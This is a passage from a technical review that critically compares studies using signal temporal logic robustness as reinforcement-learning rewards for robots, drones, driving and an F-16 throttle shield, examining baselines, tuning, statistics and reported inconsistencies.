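Balakrishnan and Deshmukh compared their windowed rewards with existing rewards on the two tasks described earlier. For the cart-pole, the baseline reward was 1 per step while the pole stayed within 12° of vertical and the cart within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. Both learners used the same version of deep Q-learning with the same settings. From early in training, the learner with the STL reward balanced the pole for longer.

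Balancing time is a good measure here because the baseline reward counts it, so any bias would favour the baseline. But the STL reward was more informative because it had tighter limits and gave partial credit. A hand-written penalty on the pole's angle and the cart's displacement could have done the same. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh plotted only balancing time and reward, so the test does not show whether their formula reduced the cart's sideways drift.

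The quadrotor baseline came from earlier work by other researchers. It penalized four quantities with fixed weights:

r = −(0.004 × distance to goal + 0.0002 × tilt + 0.0003 × rate of rotation + 0.0005 × speed).

Those researchers had chosen the weights for their own simulation, and the new simulation combined it with another environment. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh plotted each learner's own reward, normalized because the two rewards differed greatly in size. These curves can show when each learner stops improving, but not which drone flies better. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh say that the STL reward works "just as well" as the baseline and also that it performs much better, but the plot supports neither claim. Measuring each drone's distance from the goal at the end of the flight would have shown which one flew better.

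Their quadrotor formula also has the scale problem described earlier, because it combines a position margin in metres with a rotation margin in degrees per second. They warn that such differences in scale can make training erratic.

### Gaits of a four-legged robot

Temporal logic suits legged robots because a gait is a repeating pattern of footfalls. In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google, to walk at up to 0.7 m/s, trot from there up to 1.7 m/s, and bound at higher speeds. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together. In a bound, the front legs move as a pair, and so do the hind legs.

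They evaluated each requirement over the last 30 time steps, or 0.6 s, which is about one cycle of a slow walk.

| Part of the reward | Main requirements over the window |
|---|---|
| Safety | Every joint torque is at most 18 Nm, roll and pitch stay within limits, and the body stays above a minimum height |
| Tracking | Forward, sideways and turning speeds stay close to the command |
| Walk | Diagonal legs move together, and three or more feet are on the ground at some recent moment |
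| Trot | Diagonal legs move together, and exactly two feet are on the ground for a minimum share of the time |
| Bound | All feet are off the ground for a minimum share of the time, and each pair of legs lands at least once |

Of the effort terms, only the torque limit is an STL requirement. The reward also subtracts an ordinary penalty on squared torque to save energy.

Much of the timing information comes from these shares of time, which the program calculates before applying "always". If the program follows the printed definitions, some terms depend on nearly 60 past steps, but the policy receives only 15 steps of history, so its input leaves out some of what affects its reward.

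Atasever and colleagues collected 50 reference runs for each gait from three specialist policies and set the numerical limits so that nearly all the reference behaviour satisfied them. For example, an upper limit on an error was typically its 99th percentile. They had trained the specialists with a revised version of Barkour's hand-designed reward, so the STL reward built on manual reward design and contained information that the baselines lacked.

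They combined the margins within each part with the exponentially weighted soft minimum, passed the result through tanh, and added the parts with weights between 1.0 and 1.3. The sum is not sound, so high safety and tracking scores can make up for a wrong gait.

The baselines included Barkour's standard reward and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes reward code from a task description. Atasever and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, write STL formulas in place of their own. All the learners trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, for 400 million steps. A test run counted as successful if the robot's average speed was within 15% of the commanded speed. The table gives the success rate over 20 runs, followed by the energy used per unit of weight and distance.

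| Commanded speed | STL by hand | STL by GPT-5.5 | Barkour reward | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 100%; 2.1 | 100%; 2.0 | 100%; 1.1 | 100%; 1.1 |
| 1.0 m/s | 100%; 1.2 | 100%; 1.3 | 100%; 1.1 | 100%; 1.1 |
| 1.6 m/s | 100%; 1.0 | 100%; 1.3 | 100%; 1.4 | 100%; 1.0 |
| 1.9 m/s | 100%; 1.1 | 0%; 1.3 | 100%; 1.4 | 0%; fell |
| 2.0 m/s | 100%; 1.1 | 0%; 1.3 | 0%; 1.4 | 0%; fell |
| 2.1 m/s | 70%; 1.2 | 0%; 1.3 | 0%; 1.4 | 0%; fell |

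Robots trained with the Barkour reward tracked commanded speeds up to 1.9 m/s, the maximum used in training, as reliably as those trained with the hand-written STL reward, and they used about half the energy at 0.3 m/s. The STL-trained robots succeeded more often only at speeds above the training range, and the pass threshold exaggerates that difference. For example, a robot with a top speed of 1.65 m/s passes every test at 1.9 m/s, where the minimum is 1.62 m/s, but fails every test at 2.0 m/s, where the minimum is 1.70 m/s.

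The STL reward had a clearer advantage in gait. Atasever and colleagues judged the gaits by watching videos and reported that only the STL reward produced the intended gait at every speed. But the Barkour reward does not specify these gaits, so its failure to produce them is unsurprising. The result shows that designers can use STL to prescribe a footfall pattern, but not that STL does this better than another reward with the same gait terms.

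Changing gait was harder than keeping one, and no single window worked well for both speeding up from a trot to a bound and slowing down from a bound to a trot. With the 30-step window, the robot sped up successfully in at most 35% of attempts. A 10-step window raised this to between 50% and 90%, but the robot then almost always failed to slow down. With 20 steps, it slowed down successfully in at least 85% of attempts but sped up successfully in at most 30%.

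### Formulas written by language models

*From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same robot, found a less consistent advantage for STL. It used GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba, to write the structure of each formula, and took the numbers from reference runs. The program discarded any formula whose median robustness on those runs was negative.

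The experiments either prescribed the three gaits or left the gait open. With prescribed gaits, the robot trained with Qwen's formulas tracked every speed but used the wrong gait at 1.3 m/s and below. The robot trained with GPT's formulas failed to track commands of 1.9 m/s and above, and the one trained with Text2Reward fell in every run at those speeds.

When no gait was prescribed, the ranking changed. GPT's formulas and Text2Reward succeeded at every speed, while Qwen's formulas failed at 1.6 m/s and above. Atasever and colleagues mention Text2Reward's failure at high speed in the abstract, but not its perfect score without prescribed gaits. In the discussion, they conclude that "no single reward formulation universally dominates".

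Two of the perfect scores also went to robots that moved poorly. At 0.3 m/s, the robots trained with Text2Reward and with GPT's formulas still used a fast bound-like gait and bounced visibly, but every run counted as a success because their average speed was correct.

Atasever and colleagues also varied the length of the window. The table combines these results with the earlier study's results for the hand-written formulas. Each figure is the success rate averaged over nine speeds.

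| Window, in steps | GPT, gait open | Qwen, gait open | GPT, gaits prescribed | Qwen, gaits prescribed | By hand, gaits prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 56% | 56% | 61% | 100% |
| 20 | 44% | 56% | 67% | 54% | 99% |
| 30 | 67% | 56% | 67% | 28% | 96% |

Longer windows often reduced success. With a 30-step window, one stumble can keep the reward low for 0.6 s, whatever the robot does next. But with the hand-written formulas, the robot used the intended gaits consistently only when the window was at least 10 steps long. The temporal part of the reward therefore helped with footfall patterns, which depend on time, but was unnecessary for matching a commanded speed.

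Atasever and colleagues used validation tests to choose the best of the five window lengths for each language model's formulas. Text2Reward has no window to tune, and they do not describe an equivalent search over its reward programs.

### Arm tasks with an independent test of success

*Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) used a more neutral measure for robot arms. It took four tasks from ManiSkill3, a collection of simulated tasks with its own rewards and tests of success. A language model that can process video wrote STL formulas from a demonstration. The thresholds and deadlines again came from successful robot runs.

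At each step, the learner's reward included the average score of the short formulas over a recent window. The learner also received a one-time bonus for each new stage of the task, such as reaching the object or moving it to the goal.

The table shows the percentage of 128 test episodes in which the arm met ManiSkill's condition at some point, then the percentage in which it still met the condition at the end.

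| Task | STL from video | ManiSkill's reward | Text2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | 95; 93 | about 100; 84 | about 65; 23 |
| Stack a cube | 98; 95 | 73; 52 | 98; 96 |
| Place a sphere | 91; 75 | 55; 55 | Failed |
| Stand a peg upright | 59; 5 | 98; 47 | 97; 50 |
| Average | 85.8; 67.0 | 81.5; 59.5 | 65.0; 42.3 |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages, counting Text2Reward's failure as zero.)

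ManiSkill's developers designed both the baseline reward and the test, so the gains on stacking and placing are some of the strongest evidence for a logic-based reward. These gains may not come from the logic itself, since the STL reward also used successful runs and gave credit for intermediate stages. Atasever and colleagues conclude that their method beat Text2Reward on three of the four tasks, but their figures show two clear wins, a near tie on stacking and a loss on the peg task.

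The peg task shows that a badly chosen threshold can make a logic-based reward fail. The formula required the arm to release the peg and leave it standing, whereas ManiSkill's test allows the arm to keep holding it. The formula counted the peg as upright at tilts of up to 15.9°, a tolerance derived from the reference runs, although the peg tips over beyond 11.8°. The arm often let go too early, and the peg was still upright at the end in only 5% of episodes.

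The same method also trained the four-legged robot, using formulas from newer language models. Policies trained with either set of formulas succeeded at every speed from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s, as did Text2Reward's. At 0.3 m/s, the STL policies used nearly three times as much energy as Text2Reward's (2.63 against 0.91). At 1.9 m/s and above, one of the STL policies used slightly less. The Text2Reward results match those in the follow-up study exactly, although one paper attributes the code to GPT-5.5 and the other to GPT-5.6. Both papers probably report the same trained policy, so their Text2Reward results should not count as independent.

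### Learning through the simulator, then flying

In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*, Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) trained a small Crazyflie drone and a Panda robot arm on tasks in which random attempts almost never succeed. In Unlock, for example, the drone must stay in one region for 0.6 s, enter a second region within the next 2 s, and then return home. It must not enter the second region early. In Pillar Pull, it must knock away two of five pillars without toppling the plate they support.

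The method uses smoothed robustness as an objective and differentiates it through a physics simulator. It trains 64 policies at once. Each policy shares its direction of improvement with policies that behave similarly, and a repulsive term keeps the policies from becoming too alike. After training, the researchers select one policy using separate test cases.

Zheng and colleagues compared two variants of their method with PPO, soft actor-critic and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. They gave these three baselines dense rewards that they had developed over several rounds with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They trained each method with six seeds and tested it on 1,000 new starting conditions. A run counted as successful if its exact robustness was positive. The table shows the mean success rates.

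| Task | STL, 64 policies | STL, 1 policy | Dense reward, 64 policies | Best of the three baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock (drone) | 87.7% | 0% | 45.2% | 0.02% |
| Random Cue (drone) | 71.9% | 68.6% | 66.1% | 74.3% |
| Ping-pong (drone) | 11.3% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pillar Pull (drone) | 5.4% | 0% | Not tested | 0.8% |
| Random Cue (arm) | 99.98% | 93.2% | Not tested | 96.7% |
| Ping-pong (arm) | 35.8% | 7.8% | Not tested | 6.7% |

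The main comparison changes both the reward and the learning algorithm. The variant with 64 policies and a dense reward better isolates the effect of the reward. On Unlock, it succeeded in 45% of runs, whereas the standard algorithms almost never did. This suggests that the task can be learned from a dense reward and that much of the gap in the main comparison came from the algorithm. Replacing the dense reward with robustness raised success to 88%, though results varied widely between seeds. The number of policies also mattered, but the single policy had only 1/64 as much simulated experience, so that comparison can't separate the effect of diversity from the effect of more training.

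Zheng and colleagues also flew the drone. In Random Cue, a signal picks one of two regions, and the drone must first avoid that region, then enter it and stay for half a second. It succeeded in 37 of 60 real flights, so the true rate is probably between about 49% and 73%. For ping-pong, they added a protective cage and trained a new policy, which succeeded in only 0.78% of simulated runs. In 60 real attempts, the drone touched the ball 20 times and hit it into the target twice, crashing after one of those two hits. These tests show that behaviour learned from robustness can transfer to hardware, but they can't show whether it transfers better than the baselines' behaviour, because Zheng and colleagues did not fly any baseline policies.

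The three quadruped studies used only simulation. On legged hardware, engineers have used STL robustness for planning rather than as a learned reward. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) describes a controller that continually replans a walking robot's motion to maximize the robustness of a stability requirement. The paper reports push tests on hardware and a field test aboard a ship.

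### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs a measure that researchers fix before training and that favours neither reward. ManiSkill's success conditions and the cart-pole's balancing time nearly meet this standard. The sign of exact robustness is also reasonable if everyone agrees that the formula describes the task, but average robustness favours the learner trained on it. Researchers should also report quantities that the formula omits, such as energy use, which was high when the quadruped achieved perfect tracking at 0.3 m/s.

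Robustness rewards and the hand-written rewards they are compared with should receive the same tuning effort. A designer can tune the thresholds, window lengths, sharpness and margin scales of a robustness reward, just as they can tune the weights in a hand-written one. Researchers can show this effort by reporting how many training runs they spent on each reward.

For a fair comparison, the hand-designed reward should also include any obstacle radii, gait patterns or limits from expert runs that the formula includes, and both policies should have the same memory. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would build both rewards from the same margins and combine those margins by the rules of STL in one reward and by a tuned weighted sum in the other.

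Finally, researchers need to train with enough seeds. On Unlock, the dense reward's success rate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across seeds. If both rewards in a comparison vary that much, six seeds per reward give a standard error of 17 points on the difference between their mean success rates.

| Study and task | Baseline | Tuning of the baseline | Measure | Training seeds | Result for the logic reward |
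|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, arm reaches a goal | Weighted distances | Grid search | Average robustness | 4 | About equal |
| Li and colleagues, arm visits three goals | Weighted distances | Grid search | Average robustness | 4 | Much better |
| Li and colleagues, toast | Distances and gripper position | By hand | Completed trials | Not given | 10 of 10; baseline failed |
| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, cart-pole | Standard reward | None reported | Balancing time | Several | Better from early in training |
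| Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, quadrotor | Reward from earlier work | None reported for the new simulation | Each learner's own reward | Several | Inconclusive |
| Atasever and colleagues, gaits, formulas by hand | Barkour's standard reward | By the robot's developers | Speed within 15%; gait by eye | Not given | Equal speed tracking up to 1.9 m/s; better above that and on gait |
| Atasever and colleagues, gaits, formulas by language models | Text2Reward | No search reported | Speed within 15%; gait by eye | Not given | Mixed |
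| Atasever and colleagues, four arm tasks | ManiSkill's rewards | By the benchmark's developers | ManiSkill's success test | Not given | Better on two tasks, mixed on one, worse on one |
| Zheng and colleagues, drone and arm | Dense rewards written with Codex | Several rounds | Sign of exact robustness | 6 | Better on five of six tasks, with a different algorithm |

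## Evidence from driving, racing and flight

A vehicle's requirements differ in importance. It must not hit anything, it should reach its destination, and it should ride smoothly if the first two allow. Robustness does not reflect this ordering, because it scores requirements joined by "and" by their smallest margin, whichever requirement that comes from. Suppose all margins lie between −1 and 1, and one car completes its lap safely but once steers too sharply, with a steering margin of −0.2. A second car that steers gently but clips a wall, with a wall margin of −0.1, scores higher because its smallest margin is larger.

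The requirements also conflict. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025), in *HPRS*, note that a self-driving car has more than 200 rules to consider. In their example, a car must always stay above a minimum speed and never exceed a comfortable steering angle. On a tight bend, it has to break one of these two rules or hit the wall.

### Building the order into the reward

HPRS stands for hierarchical potential-based reward shaping. The designer sorts the requirements into three classes:

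- safety requirements, which must hold at every step, such as not touching the wall
- one target, such as completing a lap
- comfort requirements, which should hold as often as possible, such as speed limits, small steering angles and smooth commands.

Each requirement then gets a score between 0 and 1 for the current state. A safety score is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A target or comfort score is 1 if the margin is at least zero, so extra margin doesn't raise it. If the margin is negative, the score falls in proportion to the violation, reaching 0 at the worst possible value.

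The scores combine into a potential, in which each class counts only as far as the more important classes are satisfied. For a driving task with one safety score S, a target score T and five comfort scores C₁ to C₅, the potential is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C₁ + … + C₅).

A car that has driven half the lap in full comfort has a potential of Ψ = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. If it hits the wall, S and the potential both drop to 0. At the end of a fully comfortable lap, the potential is 7.

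The reward at each step is the change in the potential plus a base reward of 1 if the target holds. This is a form of the potential-based shaping introduced earlier, so the learner gets feedback throughout the lap. An episode ends when the car crashes, completes the lap or runs out of time.

The method takes its margins from logical predicates but does not use STL's minima, maxima or time windows. In its experiments, only the baselines use robustness as a reward.

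The hierarchy also does not strictly rank the target above comfort, because the five comfort terms together can outweigh the single target term. A lap completed with every comfort score at 0 has a potential of 2, compared with 4 for the comfortable half lap.

### Ranking policies, and what the proof covers

To compare policies trained with different rewards, Berducci and colleagues use a separate measure that does enforce the order. For each episode it is

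F = (1 if safe) + ½ (1 if the target is met) + ¼ (average share of time that the comfort requirements hold).

An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75, a safe but unfinished one scores between 1 and 1.25, and a safe, completed one scores at least 1.5, so comfort cannot make up for a crash or an unfinished lap.

Berducci and colleagues prove that their shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged when rewards are not discounted. But the base reward is given only for reaching the target, so the optimal policy is the one most likely to complete the lap, and crashing counts the same as running out of time. Suppose one policy completes 90% of laps and crashes in the rest, while another completes 89% and times out in the rest. The first earns more base reward on average, but the second scores higher on F, averaging about 1.45 against 1.35 when comfort is left out.

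Training departed from the theorem in two ways, which probably brought safety and comfort back into the objective. Such proofs require the potential to be zero when an episode ends, but the printed formula keeps its last value. A car that crashes then loses all the potential it has built up. The experiments also used a discount factor of 0.99 without discounting the potential, which adds a reward of 1% of the potential at every step. Both effects encourage the behaviour the designers wanted, but the proof does not cover them.

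### Results in simulated driving

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks, two of which involve driving. In one, a car drives alone around a walled track. In the other, it follows a lead vehicle that it doesn't control, using distance readings from a laser scanner (LiDAR), noisy speed estimates and its own recent commands. They compared five other rewards:

- the original hand-designed reward of each environment
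- TLTL robustness, paid for the whole episode, with all the requirements joined by "and"
- the windowed STL reward of Balakrishnan and Deshmukh
- a weighted sum of the separate requirements with equal weights
- the same sum with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021) give the training details in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, an earlier version of the work with the same driving results. They trained each driving policy with soft actor-critic for one million steps. For each reward, they trained ten policies with different seeds and tested each policy in 50 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision and the percentage in which the car safely completed its lap. In the remaining episodes, it ran out of time.

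| Reward | Alone: collided | Alone: completed | Following: collided | Following: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 26 | 74 | 3 | 97 |
| TLTL robustness | 62 | 32 | 6 | 12 |
| Windowed STL | 100 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Sum, equal weights | 1 | 69 | 26 | 73 |
| Sum, decreasing weights | 4 | 75 | 18 | 81 |
| HPRS | 3 | 73 | 0 | 99 |

Plain robustness failed in two ways. The car driving alone usually crashed. When following another car, it avoided a collision in 94% of episodes but completed only 12% of laps, so in 82% it stayed safe but ran out of time. The second pattern was common elsewhere. In five of the eight tasks, the TLTL policies never reached the target, and in four of those five they were safe in at least 92% of episodes. Berducci and colleagues attribute both patterns to masking, in which one dominant requirement hides the others, even after scaling.

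The listed formulas suggest how masking could lead to crashes. The wall margin is the distance to the wall, which is zero on contact and can't fall much further because the episode ends there. The margin for completing the lap is the fraction driven minus 1. For a car that crashes halfway round, the minimum of the two margins is −0.5, the same as for a car that stops safely there. A car that creeps a tenth of the way round gets −0.9. Under these two requirements, crashing doesn't lower the minimum until the lap is almost complete.

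The windowed reward may have failed for another reason. If its score includes lap progress, the score is negative until the car completes the lap, so the car could gain by crashing early. Similarly, the Hopper robot probably gained by falling when its speed threshold was too high.

The weighted sums help to show which part of HPRS mattered, because they also score every requirement at every step but lack the hierarchy. When the car drove alone, the sum with decreasing weights did as well as HPRS, so most of the improvement over TLTL in that task could have come from frequent feedback and from adding the scores instead of taking their minimum. When the car followed another car, HPRS completed 18 percentage points more laps than the better sum, which is stronger evidence for the hierarchy.

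Compared with the hand-designed reward, HPRS mainly improved safety. Cars trained with either reward completed almost the same number of solo laps, but when they failed to finish, the HPRS cars ran out of time while the others crashed. The HPRS cars also drove more comfortably. When each safe, completed lap is weighted by the share of comfort requirements met, HPRS scores 33% for driving alone and 46% for following another car, compared with 20% and 34% for the hand-designed reward.

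Policies trained with HPRS reached the target safely more often than those trained with the hand-designed reward in four of the eight tasks and less often in the other four. The largest shortfall was on a humanoid robot, where the rates were 74% with HPRS and 99% with the hand-designed reward. Berducci and colleagues write that HPRS is within 5% of the best reward on every task, but this holds only for the comfort-weighted measure, which is built from the same requirements as HPRS.

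The tuning, however, favoured the baseline, because the settings of soft actor-critic were chosen using the original rewards. The logic-based baselines also had to be rewritten for current software, and the paper acknowledges that this limits reproducibility.

### The price of comfort

Berducci and colleagues trained HPRS policies without the comfort terms to see what those terms contributed. The table shows the average percentage of time each requirement held.

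| Requirement | With comfort terms | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Alone: near the centre of the track | 39 | 33 |
| Alone: above minimum speed | 48 | 89 |
| Alone: below maximum speed | 99 | 36 |
| Alone: comfortable steering angle | 27 | 8 |
| Alone: smooth commands | 70 | 32 |
| Following: not too close | 55 | 85 |
| Following: not too far behind | 90 | 61 |
| Following: comfortable steering angle | 23 | 15 |
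| Following: smooth commands | 78 | 41 |

Berducci and colleagues conclude that the comfort terms had a positive effect in every task. On the whole they did, but the car driving alone spent half its time below the minimum speed, which may be why it ran out of time in 24% of episodes. The following car spent 45% of its time closer to the lead vehicle than the comfortable distance, compared with 15% without the comfort terms. Few designers would treat following distance as a comfort requirement on a public road. HPRS ranks the classes of requirements, but it handles conflicts within a class by adding the terms with equal weights.

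Another option is to remove safety from the reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes safety a constraint on the policy and uses the hierarchical shaping only for the target and comfort.

### Traffic rules

Conventional driving rewards already contain many of the quantities that an STL formula would use. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys rewards used in CARLA, an open simulator of urban driving. These include bonuses for reaching the goal and for each step without a collision, terms for the time gap to the car ahead and the time to an imminent collision, and penalties for jerky steering. STL adds a way to specify how long a condition may last.

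*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses it for this purpose in highway-env, a simple motorway simulator. The learner's car can change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and it observes the four nearest vehicles ahead. Three short formulas describe bad habits:

- tailgating: a car is in front and too close for 10 steps
- dawdling: the speed stays at or below 25 for 10 steps
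- lane hogging: the car stays out of the right lane for 10 steps.

As in the paper's other experiments, the formulas serve as events in a reward machine, so their robustness does not determine the size of the reward. Evaluation uses a longer formula, which is satisfied if the car ever drives above 25 for 15 steps in a row.

Each policy trained with PPO and drove 100 test episodes after every 100,000 training steps. Performance improved for all the penalties tried, and changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane changed how often the car kept right. The designer can therefore adjust the balance between rules, but must again set the weights by hand. Without a comparison with the simulator's original reward, which has only a speed term and a collision term, we can't tell whether the formulas made driving safer. The tailgating formula alone also has a loophole, since a car that drops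 back for one step in every ten never triggers it.

A driving reward can also depend only on whether the car breaks a rule, not on how badly. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), the car receives −1 for each rule it breaks in a given state. The rules come from German traffic law, which generally forbids crossing a solid line. When an obstacle blocks the lane, the reward lets the car cross the line for a small penalty. That manoeuvre would violate a single conjunction of "never cross the line" and "never hit anything".

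Robustness can also be used to train a critic without training a driving policy. The critic learns to predict how well the car will comply with traffic rules, and a motion planner can use that prediction as a cost to account for violations beyond its planning horizon.

### Waiting to stay safe

A driving policy can easily satisfy safety requirements by waiting, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. This can also happen with rewards that aren't based on logic. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a policy trained in ordinary simulated traffic often waited until the other cars had cleared an intersection.

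Designers of conventional rewards add terms to discourage overly cautious driving. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (2025) penalizes the car as much for failing to set off in time, or for exceeding the time limit, as for a collision. It also rewards speed at each moment so that the car does not wait until the vehicles ahead have left the scene. In STL, an "eventually" operator with a deadline expresses the same requirement. But the TLTL policies that followed the lead car ran out of time even though they were required to complete a lap. Including the requirement in the formula is therefore not enough if another conjunct determines the minimum robustness.

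Waiting can also distort evaluation results. *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) tests a planner in six simulated scenarios, including motorway merges and left turns, with up to 12 other vehicles. It reports closest distance and smoothness only for completed episodes, because a planner that gives up before meeting other traffic would otherwise look safe. The planner, which does not learn from a reward, handles the unequal importance of STL requirements by making some of them strict constraints and others terms in its objective that it may trade off.

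### Planning through a learned model

In the 2020 work that supplied the cart-pole example, Kapoor and colleagues used robustness to choose actions directly, without training a policy. Their method has two stages. First, the vehicle takes random actions in a simulator, and a neural network learns to predict how the state changes after each action. Then, at every step of a run, the controller

1. proposes many short sequences of actions
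2. uses the network to predict the trajectory for each sequence
3. computes the robustness of each predicted trajectory
4. shifts its proposals towards the best sequences and repeats
5. carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new state.

The planner uses the formula as its objective. The network learns only how the vehicle moves, so a designer can change the formula without retraining the network. Scoring whole sequences also avoids the credit-assignment problem.

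In an adaptive cruise control test in highway-env, a car had to follow another that braked and accelerated erratically to provoke a crash. The formula was "eventually always, 15 < gap < 50". With 400 random training runs, the controller's mean robustness was 7.68 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 5.47. The highest possible value is 17.5, at a gap of 32.5.

Kapoor and colleagues describe the robustness as consistently positive, but they do not report how many runs satisfied the formula. If the values were normally distributed, about 8% would be negative.

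The formula is also weaker than it looks, because on a finite run "eventually always" holds if the condition holds at the last sample, and its robustness equals the margin at that sample. A car that came within 1 unit of the vehicle ahead and then recovered would lose no robustness. The planner looked only two steps ahead, so in effect it steered the gap predicted for two steps later towards the middle of the range. "Always" over the whole run would have been a stricter test of safe following.

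The parking task has a similar gap. The formula requires the car to be within 0.02 of the spot in each direction at some moment. The mean robustness was 0.017 out of a possible 0.02, so the car typically came very close to the centre. But the formula doesn't constrain heading or speed, so driving across the space at an angle would also satisfy it.

Neither driving test compares the planner with a controller that has a different objective. The nearest thing to such a comparison is a test on mountain car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The planner maximized the robustness of "eventually reach the top", and Kapoor and colleagues then scored its runs with the standard reward, which also penalizes large actions. The runs averaged 89.1, just below the 90 that counts as solving the task, although Kapoor and colleagues write that the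 planner reached that level.

### A throttle filter for a simulated F-16

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a PPO policy to hold a simulated F-16 fighter at a commanded airspeed by controlling its throttle. Their reward does not use STL. It penalizes the relative speed error and abrupt throttle changes, and adds a bonus when the error is at most 5%. They tuned the reward's weights with a coarse grid search.

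The STL formula requires the airspeed to stay within a narrow band around the commanded value during the last seconds of a 60-second run. The formula is used by a shield, a filter between the policy and the engine that can replace the policy's throttle setting. The shield predicts the airspeed over the next six steps, or 0.6 s, with a linear model. It adds an error band around the prediction and looks for a throttle setting that keeps robustness positive even at the worst point in that error band.

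The band's width comes from conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on data not used to fit it and finds the size that a chosen share of those errors do not exceed. If new data resemble the old, at least that share of new errors will fall within the band, whatever the distribution.

Beirami and Islam compared the policy alone, with the conformal shield, and with what they call a rule-based STL shield. As described, the rule-based shield only limits how fast the throttle can change and never evaluates the formula. The table shows the percentage of 20 runs that satisfied the requirement. The disturbances included sensor noise, delays, a limit on throttle and, in the hardest condition, a different aerodynamic model and a sudden change in the commanded speed.

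| Condition | Requirement | PPO alone | With rate limit | With conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Within 5% for 10 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild | Within 4% for 8 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate | Within 3% for 6 s | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong | Within 2% for 5 s | 60 | 75 | 95 |

In the strong condition, the conformal shield succeeded in 19 runs, the simple rate limit in 15 and the policy alone in 12. If the shield and the policy alone were equally reliable, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The corresponding figure for the shield and the rate limit is about 18%. The experiment therefore supports filtering the throttle but does not establish that the formula improved the filter.

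The figures for the rate limit in that condition are also inconsistent. With a 2% band, robustness can't exceed 0.02, and the reported mean is 0.017. By the bound from the section on expected robustness, at least 85% of the runs must then have satisfied the formula, but the reported figure is 75%.

Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, but their error band is designed to contain only 70% of one-step errors. If errors at successive steps were independent, all six would fall within the band only about 12% of the time. They also calibrated the band without disturbances, so the 70% coverage may not hold in the strong-disturbance condition, where the shield was most needed.

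The shield slows the response. When the commanded airspeed dropped from 500 to 450 ft/s without disturbances, the policy settled in 2.3 s alone and in 6.3 s with the conformal shield. The simulation models only airspeed and engine power and assumes level flight, so it leaves out the instability that makes an F-16 hard to fly. The hand-written reward was enough to satisfy the formula in all 40 runs of the two easier conditions.

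### From the simulator to the track

The highway, cruise-control and F-16 controllers were tested only in simulation. Berducci and colleagues also ran their HPRS policies on F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth scale and carry a LiDAR scanner and a small computer. They scanned their laboratory tracks and loaded the maps into the simulator. They trained the solo policy on a narrow 21-metre loop with tight turns and a 52-metre track with long straights, then ran it on the real narrow loop. They trained and ran the car-following policy on a 13.5-metre loop. Both policies received the last three sets of sensor readings and commands, and chose a speed and steering angle ten times a second.

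According to the abstract, the transfer worked without any domain adaptation. This can only mean that the policies needed no further training on the real cars, because the simulator had prepared them for differences in hardware. During training, the simulator randomly varied the response to steering and speed commands, the top speed (between 3.5 and 4 m/s) and the noise in the speed sensor.

A composite photograph shows one car completing a full lap, and a video shows the other following its leader. Berducci and colleagues do not report the number of attempts, collisions or lap times, so the demonstration shows that transfer is possible but not how reliable it is. Zheng and colleagues measured reliability better, with 60 drone flights.

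Berducci and colleagues also argue that smoother commands make a policy easier to transfer, since real motors can't follow rapid switching. This is plausible, and the comfort terms more than doubled the time the simulated car spent using smooth commands when it drove alone. But the researchers did not test a policy trained without those terms, or one trained with the hand-designed reward, on the real track.
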